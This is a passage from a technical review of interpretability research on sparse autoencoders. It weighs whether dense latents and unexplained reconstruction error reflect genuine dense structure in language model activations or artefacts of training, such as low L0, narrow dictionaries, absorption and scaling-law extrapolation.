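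The new SAEs, trained with the dense subspace removed, learned virtually no dense latents, while the control SAEs still learned many. If dense latents were purely a by-product of training, the new SAEs should have learned them from the remaining data. More training doesn't remove dense latents, since their number stabilized within about the first 100,000 steps.

The experiment shows that dense latents depend on a particular part of the data, but not that this part is irreducibly dense. Suppose 40 unrelated features, each present on 1% of tokens, all have some component along a direction u. About a third of tokens then contain at least one of these features, and an SAE might learn a latent for u that fires on all of them. Setting the component along u to zero would remove this latent, and no dense latent would replace it. Sun and colleagues got the same result, but every feature in this example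 is rare. They suspect that some dense latents are noisy aggregates of sparse features, and say telling these apart from other dense latents remains an open challenge.

Another weakness is that the control removed as many latents as the main experiment, but not necessarily as much variance. Some of the dense latents at this layer lie partly in the directions that the unembedding ignores, which account for a substantial portion of the activations' length. If SAEs tend to assign dense latents to any direction with very high variance, removing those directions would also remove the dense latents. A control that removed equally large but rarely used directions would help distinguish the two explanations.

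### Latents in opposite pairs

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score. For latent i, with encoder weights eᵢ and dictionary direction dᵢ, it is

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is −1 for exactly opposite vectors. If a latent's best partner has similarities of −0.96 and −0.97, its score is 0.93. Two near-copies of one latent would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues found that scores approached 1 only when both similarities were close to −1.

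Latents that fired more often tended to score higher, and most latents firing on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, for Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2, and at different layers. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, reports that the two latents in a pair never fire on the same token.

This is the arrangement described earlier for a dense quantity that can be positive or negative, with one latent for u and one for −u. The pairs are therefore good evidence that an SAE is using two latents to represent a position along a single line. But they give little evidence of what the line represents, because the 40 rare features in the example above would also produce a pair if some pushed in the direction of u and others against it.

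The workshop paper also reports that dense latents are unusually similar to the SAE's bias vector (the decoder's offset c). A latent along that vector lets the SAE vary the offset from token to token. This may help reconstruction even if the model doesn't use the direction as a feature.

### The same subspace with different latents

If dense latents reflect something in the data, SAEs trained from different random starting points (seeds) should all capture it. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the subspace spanned by the dense latents is consistent across seeds, but the individual latents are not.

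If a dense subspace has several dimensions, we would expect the directions an SAE learns within it to vary with the training seed. Suppose two unrelated quantities, p along (1, 0) and q along (0, 1), take positive and negative values on every token. An SAE can represent both with four latents, one for each direction and its opposite, and two of the four fire on each token. If all four directions are rotated by 30 degrees, two latents per token still suffice. Both sets work equally well with the same number of active latents, so which one the SAE learns depends on the seed. If p and q were instead rarely nonzero, most tokens with either quantity would have only one of them. Representing such a token would take one of the original latents but two of the rotated ones, so pressure towards sparsity would favour the original directions.

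Sun and colleagues mention that because dense latents fire together so often, the SAE may learn mixtures of the model's dense features instead of the features themselves. A single dense latent can therefore be hard to interpret even if the subspace it belongs to is meaningful.

Sparse latents, like dense ones, can differ between SAEs trained with different seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026), SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on a part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. The agreement on a subspace is more informative, but Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that it also occurs with latents that aren't dense. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and matched latents whose directions had a cosine similarity of at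 least 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

The unstable latents were rarer than the stable ones, firing on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Yet the subspace they spanned in one run closely matched the subspaces they spanned in other runs. Some overlap is expected, because the unstable latents effectively spanned about 60% of all the dimensions. So unstable latents can span a stable subspace even when they are rare.

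Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features, so each feature appeared in 8% of the data on average, just below the usual threshold for "dense". SAEs trained on these data recovered the first 80 features almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared across runs only about a quarter of the time, though the subspace was more consistent across SAEs than chance would predict.

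If the eight features are drawn at random, more than 80% of the data points contain at least one of the 20 and so generally have a component in the plane. The plane is therefore a dense subspace by the definition used here, even though none of the features in it is dense. So although stability across seeds is good evidence that dense latents are not accidents of training, it can't show that the features behind them are dense.

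### What the dense latents respond to

A more direct approach is to find out what individual dense latents represent. If one varies with a quantity that exists on every token, the aggregate explanation becomes less plausible. Sun and colleagues used automated tests, with cut-offs chosen for illustration, to sort the dense latents of Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 latents each into six classes.

| Class | Test | Cut-off |
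|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the text | Above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | Share of changes in the model's output that go the intended way when the latent is strengthened | Above 75% |
| Nullspace | Fraction of the encoder weights' length in the 10 directions that the unembedding matrix most nearly ignores | Above 0.2 |
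| Alphabet | Share of the 100 tokens a latent most promotes, or most suppresses, that start with the same character | At least 90% |
| Meaningful-word | How well "this token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb" predicts firing (AUC) | Above 0.75 |
| Principal component | Cosine similarity with the direction of greatest variance | Above 0.75 |

Position latents are the class of dense latents that best fits the argument for dense storage. Sun and colleagues projected the activations from 5,000 texts, each 1,024 tokens long, onto each dense latent's direction. They used the projection instead of the latent's own value because they suspected that the direction carries information about position even where the latent stays below its threshold. Latents that vary with distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10, and those that vary with distance from the start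 of the text occur throughout the model.

Sun and colleagues found that inserting extra newlines for formatting did not affect one latent that fires at the start of paragraphs, which suggests that it reflects real paragraph breaks and not just the newline character. However, the test's cut-off, a rank correlation of 0.4, is loose. At that level, position accounts for only 16% of the variation in the ranking, so a latent can pass and still mostly represent something else. Distance from the last full stop also correlates with distance from the last newline, which makes the sentence and paragraph latents hard to tell apart.

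Some dense latents in the middle layers are context-binding. They fire on long stretches of text about one topic, but the topic differs between texts. One pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from passages about finding a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that such directions might work like registers that hold whichever idea is currently active.

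They tested this by steering, or changing the activations while the model generates text. They removed a pair's direction from the activation and added back one of the two latents at twice its earlier strength in that text. Another language model then classified the continuation as closer to passages that had activated the first latent or to passages that had activated the second. If steering had no real effect, about half of the cases where it changed the classification would change in the intended way. For two of the best pairs, 76.5% and 81.5% did.

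Sun and colleagues also point out that the judge rarely found the match unclear when the example passages came from the same text (2% to 5% of cases for the 11 pairs they list), but often did when the passages came from other texts (53% to 80%). This comparison is weaker evidence, because a continuation of a text about healthcare will resemble other passages from that text more than it resembles unrelated ones, whatever the latent represents. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these latents might represent general properties that are hard to name.

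At layer 25, 99.6% of latents fall below the cut-off for the nullspace class. Of the few above it, 75% are dense, and these dense ones make up 40% of all the dense latents in that SAE. This class connects dense latents to research on entropy neurons. When Sun and colleagues removed the information along the direction of one latent in the class (latent 14325), the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are, changed far more than it did for 50 random latents. The change was smaller when they held the normalisation factor constant. The combined activation of this latent and its opposite partner also correlated strongly with the entropy.

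These results make latent 14325 the best example of a dense latent with a known function. It doesn't represent the whole class, because removing some of the other nullspace latents had a negligible effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that these may carry other signals. The cut-off of 0.2 is again loose. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions would have about 0.07 of its length in the 10 chosen directions, so a latent at 0.2 is clearly unusual, but 96% of its squared length lies outside those directions.

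In the same SAE, 114 alphabet latents each promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular character. Latent 15287, for example, fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it most affects begin with R. These latents relate to the token the model is about to produce, not the one it has just read. Only 21 of the 114 are dense, but they make up 20% of the SAE's dense latents.

The other 93 are the same kind of latent but fire less often. One for words beginning with "br" fires on 0.6% of tokens. Sun and colleagues attribute the range of firing rates to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a broad feature into several narrower ones. The 10% threshold therefore separates latents of the same kind, and many sparse latents for particular beginnings could in principle replace a dense one for "begins with B". Of the six classes, this one gives the least support to the idea that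 some information can't be coded sparsely.

Many dense latents in the early layers are **meaningful-word latents**, which fire mainly on words that carry content, rather than words like "the" and "in". Sun and colleagues tested this on about 200,000 tokens from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English text labelled by part of speech. Single categories such as "verb" predicted firing poorly, but the combined category of meaningful words reached an AUC of about 0.8 for many latents, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AUC of 0.8 could mean that 80% of the tokens on which a latent fires are meaningful words and 80% of the remaining tokens are not. The distinction is dense by nature because both groups of words are common.

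**Principal component.** *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, another workshop paper that preceded the full study, reports that dense latents align with the directions in which activations vary most. The full study found this only partly true. One pair of opposite latents consistently reconstructs most of the first principal component, but the other dense latents don't have a large share of their length even in the top five components. Dense latents are therefore not just the directions PCA would find. Changing the L0 or the dictionary size neither removed the latents aligned with the first component nor added many more. These latents generally have no obvious interpretation, so they are explained only in that we know which direction they reconstruct.

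Sun and colleagues report that they explain fewer than half of the dense latents. At layer 25, the nullspace and alphabet classes together cover about 60% of them, assuming the classes don't overlap, so the unexplained share is presumably larger in other layers. Most of the analysis also uses one model and one SAE per layer. The results establish that some dense latents have a function, but they aren't enough to assume that the rest do.

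### How the dense subspace changes through the model

If a model stores general-purpose information in fixed directions, those directions should persist from layer to layer. Sun and colleagues compared the subspaces spanned by latents that fire on more than 20% of tokens, measuring the median angle between each pair. The angles were small among layers 0 to 4 and among layers 10 to 22, so each of these ranges has its own fairly stable dense subspace. The subspaces in the last few layers differ sharply from both. There are also more dense latents in the last two layers, where the nullspace and alphabet latents appear.

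As a comparison, Sun and colleagues randomly picked 100 non-dense latents from each layer and found angles near 90 degrees. This comparison may exaggerate how unusual the dense subspace is. With 16,384 latents per layer, two random samples of 100 would share less than one feature on average, even if every sparse feature persisted unchanged through the whole model. The small angles for dense latents are evidence that dense directions persist, but not that they persist more than sparse ones do.

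### Dense features in a dictionary of 30 million

A larger dictionary might break dense latents into sparse ones. Brian Chen and Josh Batson examined a very large dictionary, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, in "Interpretable dense features", a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to reproduce the outputs of parts of the model (here the feedforward layers) rather than its own input activations.

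Chen and Batson looked at the 10 features that fired most often and found plausible interpretations for six. Many related to syntax or to how text is divided into tokens. One responded to content words, and others to newlines, commas, or places where a sentence might end. The content-word feature resembles one kind of dense latent found in SAEs. Chen and Batson had expected feature splitting to break such features into sparser parts in a dictionary of this size. Because that didn't happen, they suspect that all 10 have some interpretable role.

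The note modestly supports the view that dense features are real. It covers only 10 features, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the results in these updates like preliminary findings that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Several of the features are dense simply because they respond to common tokens, such as commas and newlines. Most tokens are not commas or newlines, so a sparse code still represents these features well. Information such as position or confidence is harder for a sparse code to represent because it has a value on every token.

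The transcoder features did not form opposite pairs. The two with the most complementary meanings, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it might, had a similarity of only −0.14. Chen and Batson point out that transcoder features need not come in opposite pairs, because each represents a step in the computation, whereas an SAE latent represents a direction in the activations. The absence of pairs therefore doesn't count against a dense subspace, but the transcoder result doesn't confirm the one Sun and colleagues found either.

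### Dense latents and the missing variance

The dense subspace that Sun and colleagues removed at layer 25 held information that the original SAE was already reconstructing, at least partly. Their results therefore aren't evidence about the quarter of the variance that a Gemma Scope SAE leaves unexplained in a middle layer, or about a dense remainder such as Gaussian noise. They are relevant to attempts to eliminate dense latents with a penalty. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* uses such a penalty and acknowledges in its discussion that the method might be splitting up real dense subspaces.

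Dense structure could still add to the error indirectly by using up the sparsity budget. At layer 25, about 105 dense latents each fire on at least 10% of tokens, so together they would account for at least 10 of the latents firing on an average token.

Some error could also come from the dense quantities themselves. In a JumpReLU SAE, neither latent of an opposite pair fires when the quantity is too close to zero. Suppose a quantity is spread evenly between −4 and 4 and both thresholds are 1. Neither latent fires on a quarter of tokens, but the values on those tokens are small and make up only 1.6% of the quantity's total squared size. Thresholds alone would therefore leave little of a strong dense quantity in the error. A more direct check would be to measure how much of the reconstruction error lies in the dense subspace. Sun and colleagues studied where dense latents come from and did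 not measure this.

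## The case that the dense part is an artefact of fitting

An SAE can have dense latents, a large reconstruction error, or both, even when the data are just a sum of rare features. According to the artefact view, training flaws explain these symptoms in language models, so there is no need to posit a dense component in the activations. Several such flaws are well documented, but most can explain only one of the two symptoms, and one makes dense latents rarer.

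| Flaw | Effect on dense latents | Effect on reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Latents can't be negative | Splits one dense direction into a pair | Small if the SAE learns both halves |
| L0 is too low | None directly | Can be large |
| The dictionary is too narrow | Can merge rare features into a dense latent | Can be large |
| Specific latents replace a general one on some tokens (absorption) | Makes general latents fire less often | None if feature strengths are constant |
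| An L1 penalty shrinks latent values | Doesn't discourage weak, frequent firing | Falls mostly on weak features |
| The encoder makes a single pass | None directly | Depends on how much directions overlap |

### Latents that can't go negative

Opposite pairs are the easiest evidence to explain as an artefact. They arise because latents in ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs can't be negative. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that this splits concepts that lie along a single line, such as male versus female. Their AbsTopK SAE keeps the k values with the largest magnitude, including negative ones. In one example, a single latent was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

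They compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. AbsTopK had lower reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. They also ran six benchmark tasks on eight combinations of model and layer. AbsTopK scored best in all eight combinations on two tasks, including one that tests whether removing latents can rid a classifier of a spurious correlation. On each of the other four tasks, another SAE scored higher in one or two combinations. Using latents to steer Gemma 2 2B towards safer answers at layer 12 lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 52.2 to 51.3 with AbsTopK and to 49.1 with TopK.

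A single signed latent can replace a pair of ordinary latents, but it still represents the same dense direction. If the earlier quantity is spread evenly between −4 and 4, with thresholds of 1, each latent of an ordinary pair fires on 37.5% of tokens, while a single signed latent fires on 75%. L0 stays the same because only one latent of the pair fires at a time. Two latents that each fire on 6% of tokens would become one that fires on 12%, which counts as dense. Requiring latents to be non-negative therefore increases the number of latents per dense direction, but it also makes each one look sparser than the direction is.

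### An L0 that is too low

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, the number of features present on an average token, and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns the wrong directions. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between a simpler code and a more accurate one.

Their proof includes a small example with two features, both of strength 1, at right angles to each other. The first appears alone on 40% of tokens, both appear together on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. Only one latent may fire per token. If that latent matches the first feature exactly, the SAE misses the second feature whenever both are present, and the average squared error is 0.4. If the latent instead mixes the two features in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4, the squared error is 0.31 on tokens with the first feature alone and 0.08 on tokens with both, for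 an average of 0.15. Training therefore moves the latent away from the true feature. They prove that this pressure exists for any number of features, as long as some tokens contain more features than the number of latents allowed to fire.

One simulation used five features, each present on 40% of inputs, and the first feature correlated with the other four. An SAE with the correct L0 of 2 recovered all five. Another SAE started from the correct solution but was trained with an L0 of 1.8. During training, its latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the first feature, with a negative sign when the correlation was negative.

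A larger simulation had 50 features and a correct L0 of 11. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73. The true dictionary, held to the same L0, did worse, at 4.88. At an L0 of 11 the SAE learned the true features exactly, so the error at 5 comes from the limit on L0 and not from anything the dictionary couldn't express. (Most of these 50 features appear on more than 10% of inputs. A high firing rate doesn't by itself stop an SAE from learning a feature correctly.)

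This could also explain the floor in Gao and colleagues' scaling law, without dense noise. If tokens contain more than k features, some error will remain at any practical width even if every feature is sparse. Avoiding this error would require a separate latent for each combination of features at each mixture of strengths.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and they put the correct value at about 200 to 250 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0, and measured the average absolute cosine similarity between dictionary directions, which rises when many latents share parts of the same features. This similarity jumped when L0 fell below about 200, and small sets of latents were also most useful for classifying text at around that value. The Gemma Scope SAE that leaves a quarter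 of the variance unexplained is also at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and its L0 is about 80.

So part of that quarter is probably due to a tight budget, but it's much harder to say how large a part. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their measure is better at ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low than at finding the best one. A best L0 of 200 also wouldn't imply 200 sparse features per token, since a 50-dimensional dense subspace would take up about 50 of those latents. A more informative test is whether the error approaches zero near the supposedly correct L0, which can't be determined from the similarity between dictionary directions.

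A low L0 doesn't explain dense latents. The average firing rate is L0 divided by the number of latents, so raising L0 from 200 to 2,000 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents raises the average from 0.6% to 6%. Raising an L0 that is too low would, if anything, produce more dense latents.

### A dictionary that is too narrow

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs that have fewer latents than there are features. In such an SAE, a latent that mainly tracks one feature also picks up part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. They call this hedging.

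Their simplest experiments used two features and an SAE with a single latent. The first feature appeared on 25% of inputs.

| How often the second feature appears | What the latent learned |
|---|---|
| 20% of inputs, independently of the first | The first feature only |
| 20% of inputs with the first, never without it | The first feature plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| 20% with the first, 10% without it | A mixture under a weak L1 penalty, the first feature only under a strong one |
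| 10% with the first, 20% without it | The first feature minus some of the second, whatever the penalty |

In the last two cases, an SAE with two latents learned both features correctly.

Hedging could plausibly turn rare features into a dense latent. Suppose 20% of tokens are computer code. Thirty features, all of strength 1 and at right angles to each other, each appear on a random 10% of code tokens and nowhere else, so each is present on only 2% of all tokens. The SAE has one latent left for all 30. If that latent tracks a single feature, it reduces the squared error by an average of 0.02 per token. If it points along the average of all 30, it reduces the error by 0.078, almost four times as much, but it fires on 19% of tokens and corresponds to no single feature in the data. A penalty on firing discourages this, but in this example the penalty per firing would have to exceed a third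 of a feature's squared strength to prevent it.

The SAE's offset is affected too. In the case with independent features, it picked up the second feature at a strength of 0.2, the feature's average value. This is too high for the 80% of inputs without the feature and too low for the 20% with it. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that dense latents resemble the offset, which may be partly because they correct errors of this kind.

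To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents contained parts of features that the new latents now track, the old latents' directions should shift along those of the new latents. They compared this shift with the shift along 64 random directions, and used a copy of the SAE without the extra latents as a control. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the number of latents grew but was still above zero at 65,536.

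If dense latents arose mainly because dictionaries are too narrow, they should break up in larger ones, but the most frequent features in Chen and Batson's 30-million-feature dictionary did not. Hedging also doesn't explain well the dense latents that have a known function, such as the one that regulates the model's confidence. It is still a plausible explanation for some of the dense latents that nobody has been able to interpret, and Sun and colleagues' experiment, which removed the dense subspace and retrained, can't rule it out.

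### Gaps in general latents

Wider dictionaries reduce hedging but worsen absorption. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that a latent for a general feature can fail to fire on tokens where a more specific latent does. For example, "short" starts with S, so an accurate code would activate both a "short" latent and a "starts with S" latent. An SAE can activate one fewer latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leaving the general latent inactive on that word.

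They reproduced this with four features, one present on 25% of inputs and three present on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE learned all four. When one of the rarer features appeared only alongside the common one, its latent learned the sum of the two directions, and the common feature's latent stopped firing on those inputs.

"A is for Absorption" describes a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B in which latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085 fires there instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. When the model had to name the first letter of "short", switching off latent 1085 had by far the largest effect of any latent. The effect disappeared when the "starts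 with S" component was removed from latent 1085's direction. The paper calls this absorption and reports it in every language model SAE tested.

On the artefact view, a general feature can seem to be missing from a sparse code when it is actually spread across many latents. Someone looking for a latent that tracks nouns might find one that fails to activate on some nouns for no clear reason, and conclude that SAEs can't represent nouns, even though hundreds of latents for particular nouns each represent part of the category.

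But absorption can't explain why dense latents exist, because it lowers the firing rates of general latents. In the four-feature example, the common feature's latent fires on 20% of inputs instead of 25%. Without absorption, there would probably be more dense latents. *Matryoshka* SAEs, which counter absorption by making the first part of the dictionary reconstruct the activations on its own, should therefore have more of them. The LessWrong post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* predicts that these SAEs will be much better at finding general, high-frequency concepts such as parts of speech.

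The effect of absorption on reconstruction error depends on how feature strengths vary. In the simulation, strengths were constant and absorption did not increase the error. Suppose the general feature has a strength of 1 or 3, equally often, whenever the specific feature is present at a strength of 1. The combined latent can only add a fixed amount of the general feature, and the best amount is 2. The squared error is then 1 on each of these tokens, a fifth of the general feature's average squared strength of 5. Absorption would still lower the SAE's total loss if the sparsity penalty were more than 1 for each latent that fires. Features that appear on every token with varying strength, such as position in the text, can incur this kind of error.

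### Shrinkage and one-pass encoding

An L1 penalty makes a sparse autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. This is called shrinkage, and it affects weak features most, proportionally. With λ = 2, each value comes out too low by 1, so the squared error is 1% of the squared strength for a feature of strength 10, but 25% for a feature of strength 2. The penalty also depends on the total size of the values, not on how many are nonzero, so a latent that fires at 0.1 on every token adds the same penalty as one that fires at 10 on 1% of tokens.

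In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) eliminated shrinkage with an SAE that uses separate steps to choose which latents fire and to estimate their values. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, it needed about half as many firing latents as earlier SAEs for a comparable reconstruction. Shrinkage was therefore a serious source of error in early SAEs. But it doesn't explain the current shortfall or dense latents, because both occur in JumpReLU SAEs trained without an L1 penalty, such as those in Gemma Scope.

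The encoder's limits also affect current SAEs. Finding the best sparse code for a fixed dictionary usually takes many steps. An algorithm estimates the latents, computes what remains unexplained and corrects the estimate. Zhu and colleagues show that a standard SAE encoder is the first of these steps, with learned weights in place of the dictionary's own. The choice of penalty determines whether that step is a ReLU, a JumpReLU or a TopK.

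In the earlier three-direction example, a token containing A and C at strength 5 gave readings of only 2 for each. An SAE that uses those values reconstructs (0.8, −1.6) instead of (2, −4), which leaves 36% of the squared length as error, even though the dictionary is perfect and the right two latents fire. Repeating the correction with the same latents cuts the error to 13%, then 5%, and further repeats bring it towards zero.

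A learned one-pass encoder can have weights that read A and C correctly when they occur together but fail when B and C do. For example, it could compute C from the second coordinate alone. On a token with B and C at strength 5, the activation is (−3, 1), and those weights give a negative value for C, so C doesn't fire.

Those three directions overlap far more than most directions would in a language model. If 80 equally strong features pointed in random directions in 2,304 dimensions, reading each by projection would leave only about 3% of the squared length as error. Related features that occur together may overlap much more than random directions do, so the true figure could be higher. An encoder can also choose the wrong latents. To test how much of the error comes from the encoder, researchers can keep a trained dictionary and replace its encoder, as Engels, Smith and Tegmark did for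 Gemma Scope with an iterative method called gradient pursuit.

### Penalising frequent latents

If dense latents are an artefact, it should be possible to train an SAE without them at little cost. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried this in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025). They point out that the usual L0 penalty depends only on the average firing rate. Some latents can fire constantly as long as others fire rarely enough to compensate. Their alternative adds a term for the squared firing rate. Up to a constant, with pᵢ the share of tokens on which latent i fires, it is

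penalty = Σ (pᵢ + pᵢ²/φ)

The new term is small for latents that fire much less often than φ and dominates for those that fire much more often. They chose φ to suppress latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens.

The SAEs had about 131,000 latents and were trained on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The penalty largely eliminated the high-frequency latents and hardly changed the distribution of firing rates among the rest. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the standard penalty, but compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

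To measure interpretability, Smith and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each latent from examples, then predict how strongly the latent would fire on new text. A simple average over latents showed no clear pattern, with the JumpReLU SAEs slightly behind. They prefer an average weighted by firing rate, because an uninterpretable latent does more harm if it fires constantly than if it fires rarely. By that measure, the new penalty tended to beat the standard one, though Gated SAEs did best at low L0. The score also rose with L0 beyond a certain point, which did not happen with the TopK and Gated SAEs, and they have no good explanation for this.

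This is the best evidence for the artefact view, because it shows that a reasonably accurate SAE doesn't need many dense latents. But the directions behind those latents could still be real, since Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may just split a dense latent into several rarer ones.

Such a division can leave the reconstruction and the L0 unchanged. For example, suppose a quantity along a direction u is positive on half of tokens and negative on the other half, and every token belongs to one of 20 equally common topics, each with its own feature. An ordinary SAE uses one latent for u and one for −u, each firing on 50% of tokens. Another SAE could use 40 latents, one for u and one for −u within each topic, each firing on 2.5% of tokens. (A one-pass encoder can do this by giving each latent a large weight on its topic's direction and an equally large negative offset.) With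 φ = 0.1, the penalty falls from 6 for the first SAE to 1.25 for the second. The second SAE has no dense latents for u, although the quantity along u is still nonzero on every token.

A reader commenting on the post also questioned the penalty's rationale. The standard penalty relates to finding a short description of the activations, but the reader saw no comparable reason why the spread of firing rates should matter. The researchers replied that an ad hoc training method is fine if the evaluation measures what one cares about. The reader agreed but doubted that automated interpretability scores do this. In the example with 20 topics, those scores might even improve, since "positive u in legal text" could be easier to describe than u itself.

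McDougall and colleagues used a version of this penalty against dense latents in Gemma Scope 2, alongside another that holds L0 near a target. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, all the models in the suite use the penalty on dense latents. Dense structure could still show up in these SAEs in other ways. Many rare latents with nearly the same dictionary direction would suggest that the penalty had split a dense latent. If the penalty had instead made the SAE drop the dense latent's direction, the reconstruction error would be unusually large along that direction.

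## The case that the remainder is unlearned or curved features

Even with a suitable L0 and a good encoder, an SAE leaves error if its dictionary lacks directions needed to reconstruct the activations. Some of the model's features may be so rare that the SAE has not yet learned a latent for them. Others may vary along a curve or a surface, which no single direction can fit. If so, the remainder would consist of ordinary sparse features, and explaining it would not require a dense component.

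### Rare features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as dividing N latents among features. In their simplest case, feature i has strength 1 on a fraction pᵢ of tokens and 0 on the rest. The feature adds pᵢ to the average loss if it has no latent, and only the sparsity penalty, λpᵢ, if it has one. Giving it a latent therefore lowers the loss by (1 − λ)pᵢ, so the loss is lowest when the N latents cover the N most common features. Michaud and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier work at Anthropic, where SAEs learned concepts roughly in order of their frequency in the data.

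How much error the other features leave depends on how quickly frequencies fall. Michaud and colleagues assume a power law, with pᵢ proportional to i^−(1+α), which makes the error from missing features shrink as N^−α. If all features are equally strong and nearly at right angles to each other, they leave this share of the squared length:

| Latents | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 12.8% | 0.6% |
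| 131,072 | 8.5% | 0.2% |
| 1,048,576 | 5.6% | 0.07% |

At α = 0.2, reducing the error to 1% would take nearly 6 billion latents.

This error would look diffuse. With 16,384 latents and α = 0.2, the most common missing feature accounts for only about 0.001% of the error. If the missing features point in random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the 20 strongest directions in the error account for about 1% of it, almost the same as for Gaussian noise. Unlike noise, the error on a single token would still be a sum of a few directions, but this difference would be hard to see if a typical token contained dozens of missing features.

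The value of α in real models is uncertain. Michaud and colleagues measured how firing rates decline from the most to the least active latents in Gemma Scope SAEs. They found slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, which they took to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. At those values, rare features would leave almost nothing unexplained. But the slope in their formula is −(1 + α), so a slope of −0.74 would mean an α of −0.26, and rare features could then make up most of the total. Absorption also makes firing rates an imperfect guide to feature frequencies. A second estimate, from language model scaling laws, gives an α of 0.07 to 0.34, but Michaud and colleagues call it highly speculative.

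There is better evidence that some features are missing. Engels and colleagues cite Bussmann and colleagues, who found that larger SAEs learn features that smaller ones lack entirely, as well as finer versions of features the smaller ones already have.

### The constant in the scaling law

If missing features were the only source of error, it would keep falling towards zero as dictionaries grew. Gao and colleagues expected this when they wrote *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* in 2024, since an arbitrarily large autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly. But their scaling laws fitted substantially better with a constant term. For GPT-4, the constant was

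B(k) = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

which is about 19% of the variance at k = 50. With 16 million latents, the size of their largest SAE, the formula gives a total error of about 27%, of which only 8 percentage points would shrink with a wider dictionary.

Gao and colleagues propose that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, with Gaussian noise as the extreme case. They trained SAEs with k = 32 on 768-dimensional Gaussian data, and the error fell as N^−0.04, compared with about N^−0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of similar dimension.

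So noise doesn't produce a true constant either. Going from 16,384 latents to a million would reduce the error from noise by 15%, and the error on GPT-2 small activations by about two thirds. The error on a mixture of the two would level off over that range and appear to have a floor. The error from rare features with a small α would also decline slowly, so we can't tell from the constant whether noise or rare features are responsible.

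The constant is also an extrapolation to dictionaries far larger than any that researchers have trained. Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train their 16-million-latent SAE to convergence, so they did not use it to fit their law for converged SAEs. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits a similar law to SAEs with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents, and its constant works out to about 7% at k = 50. Those widths span only a factor of four, which is a weak basis for predicting where the error stops falling.

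Zaher and colleagues fitted laws with and without a constant to the same Gemma Scope SAEs. At three layers of Gemma 2 2B, with k = 50, the exponent was 0.38 to 0.40 with the constant and 0.12 to 0.23 without it. The choice of law therefore determines whether the fit shows a fast decline to a floor or a slow decline with no floor. The law with a constant scored better than three alternatives, including a sum of two power laws, at five of the six layers they tested, on a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters.

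However, the widest of these SAEs were undertrained. Those with a million latents were trained on 16 billion tokens, about a quarter of what Gao and colleagues' convergence rule requires. Undertraining raises the error of the widest SAEs most, which makes any error floor look higher than it is.

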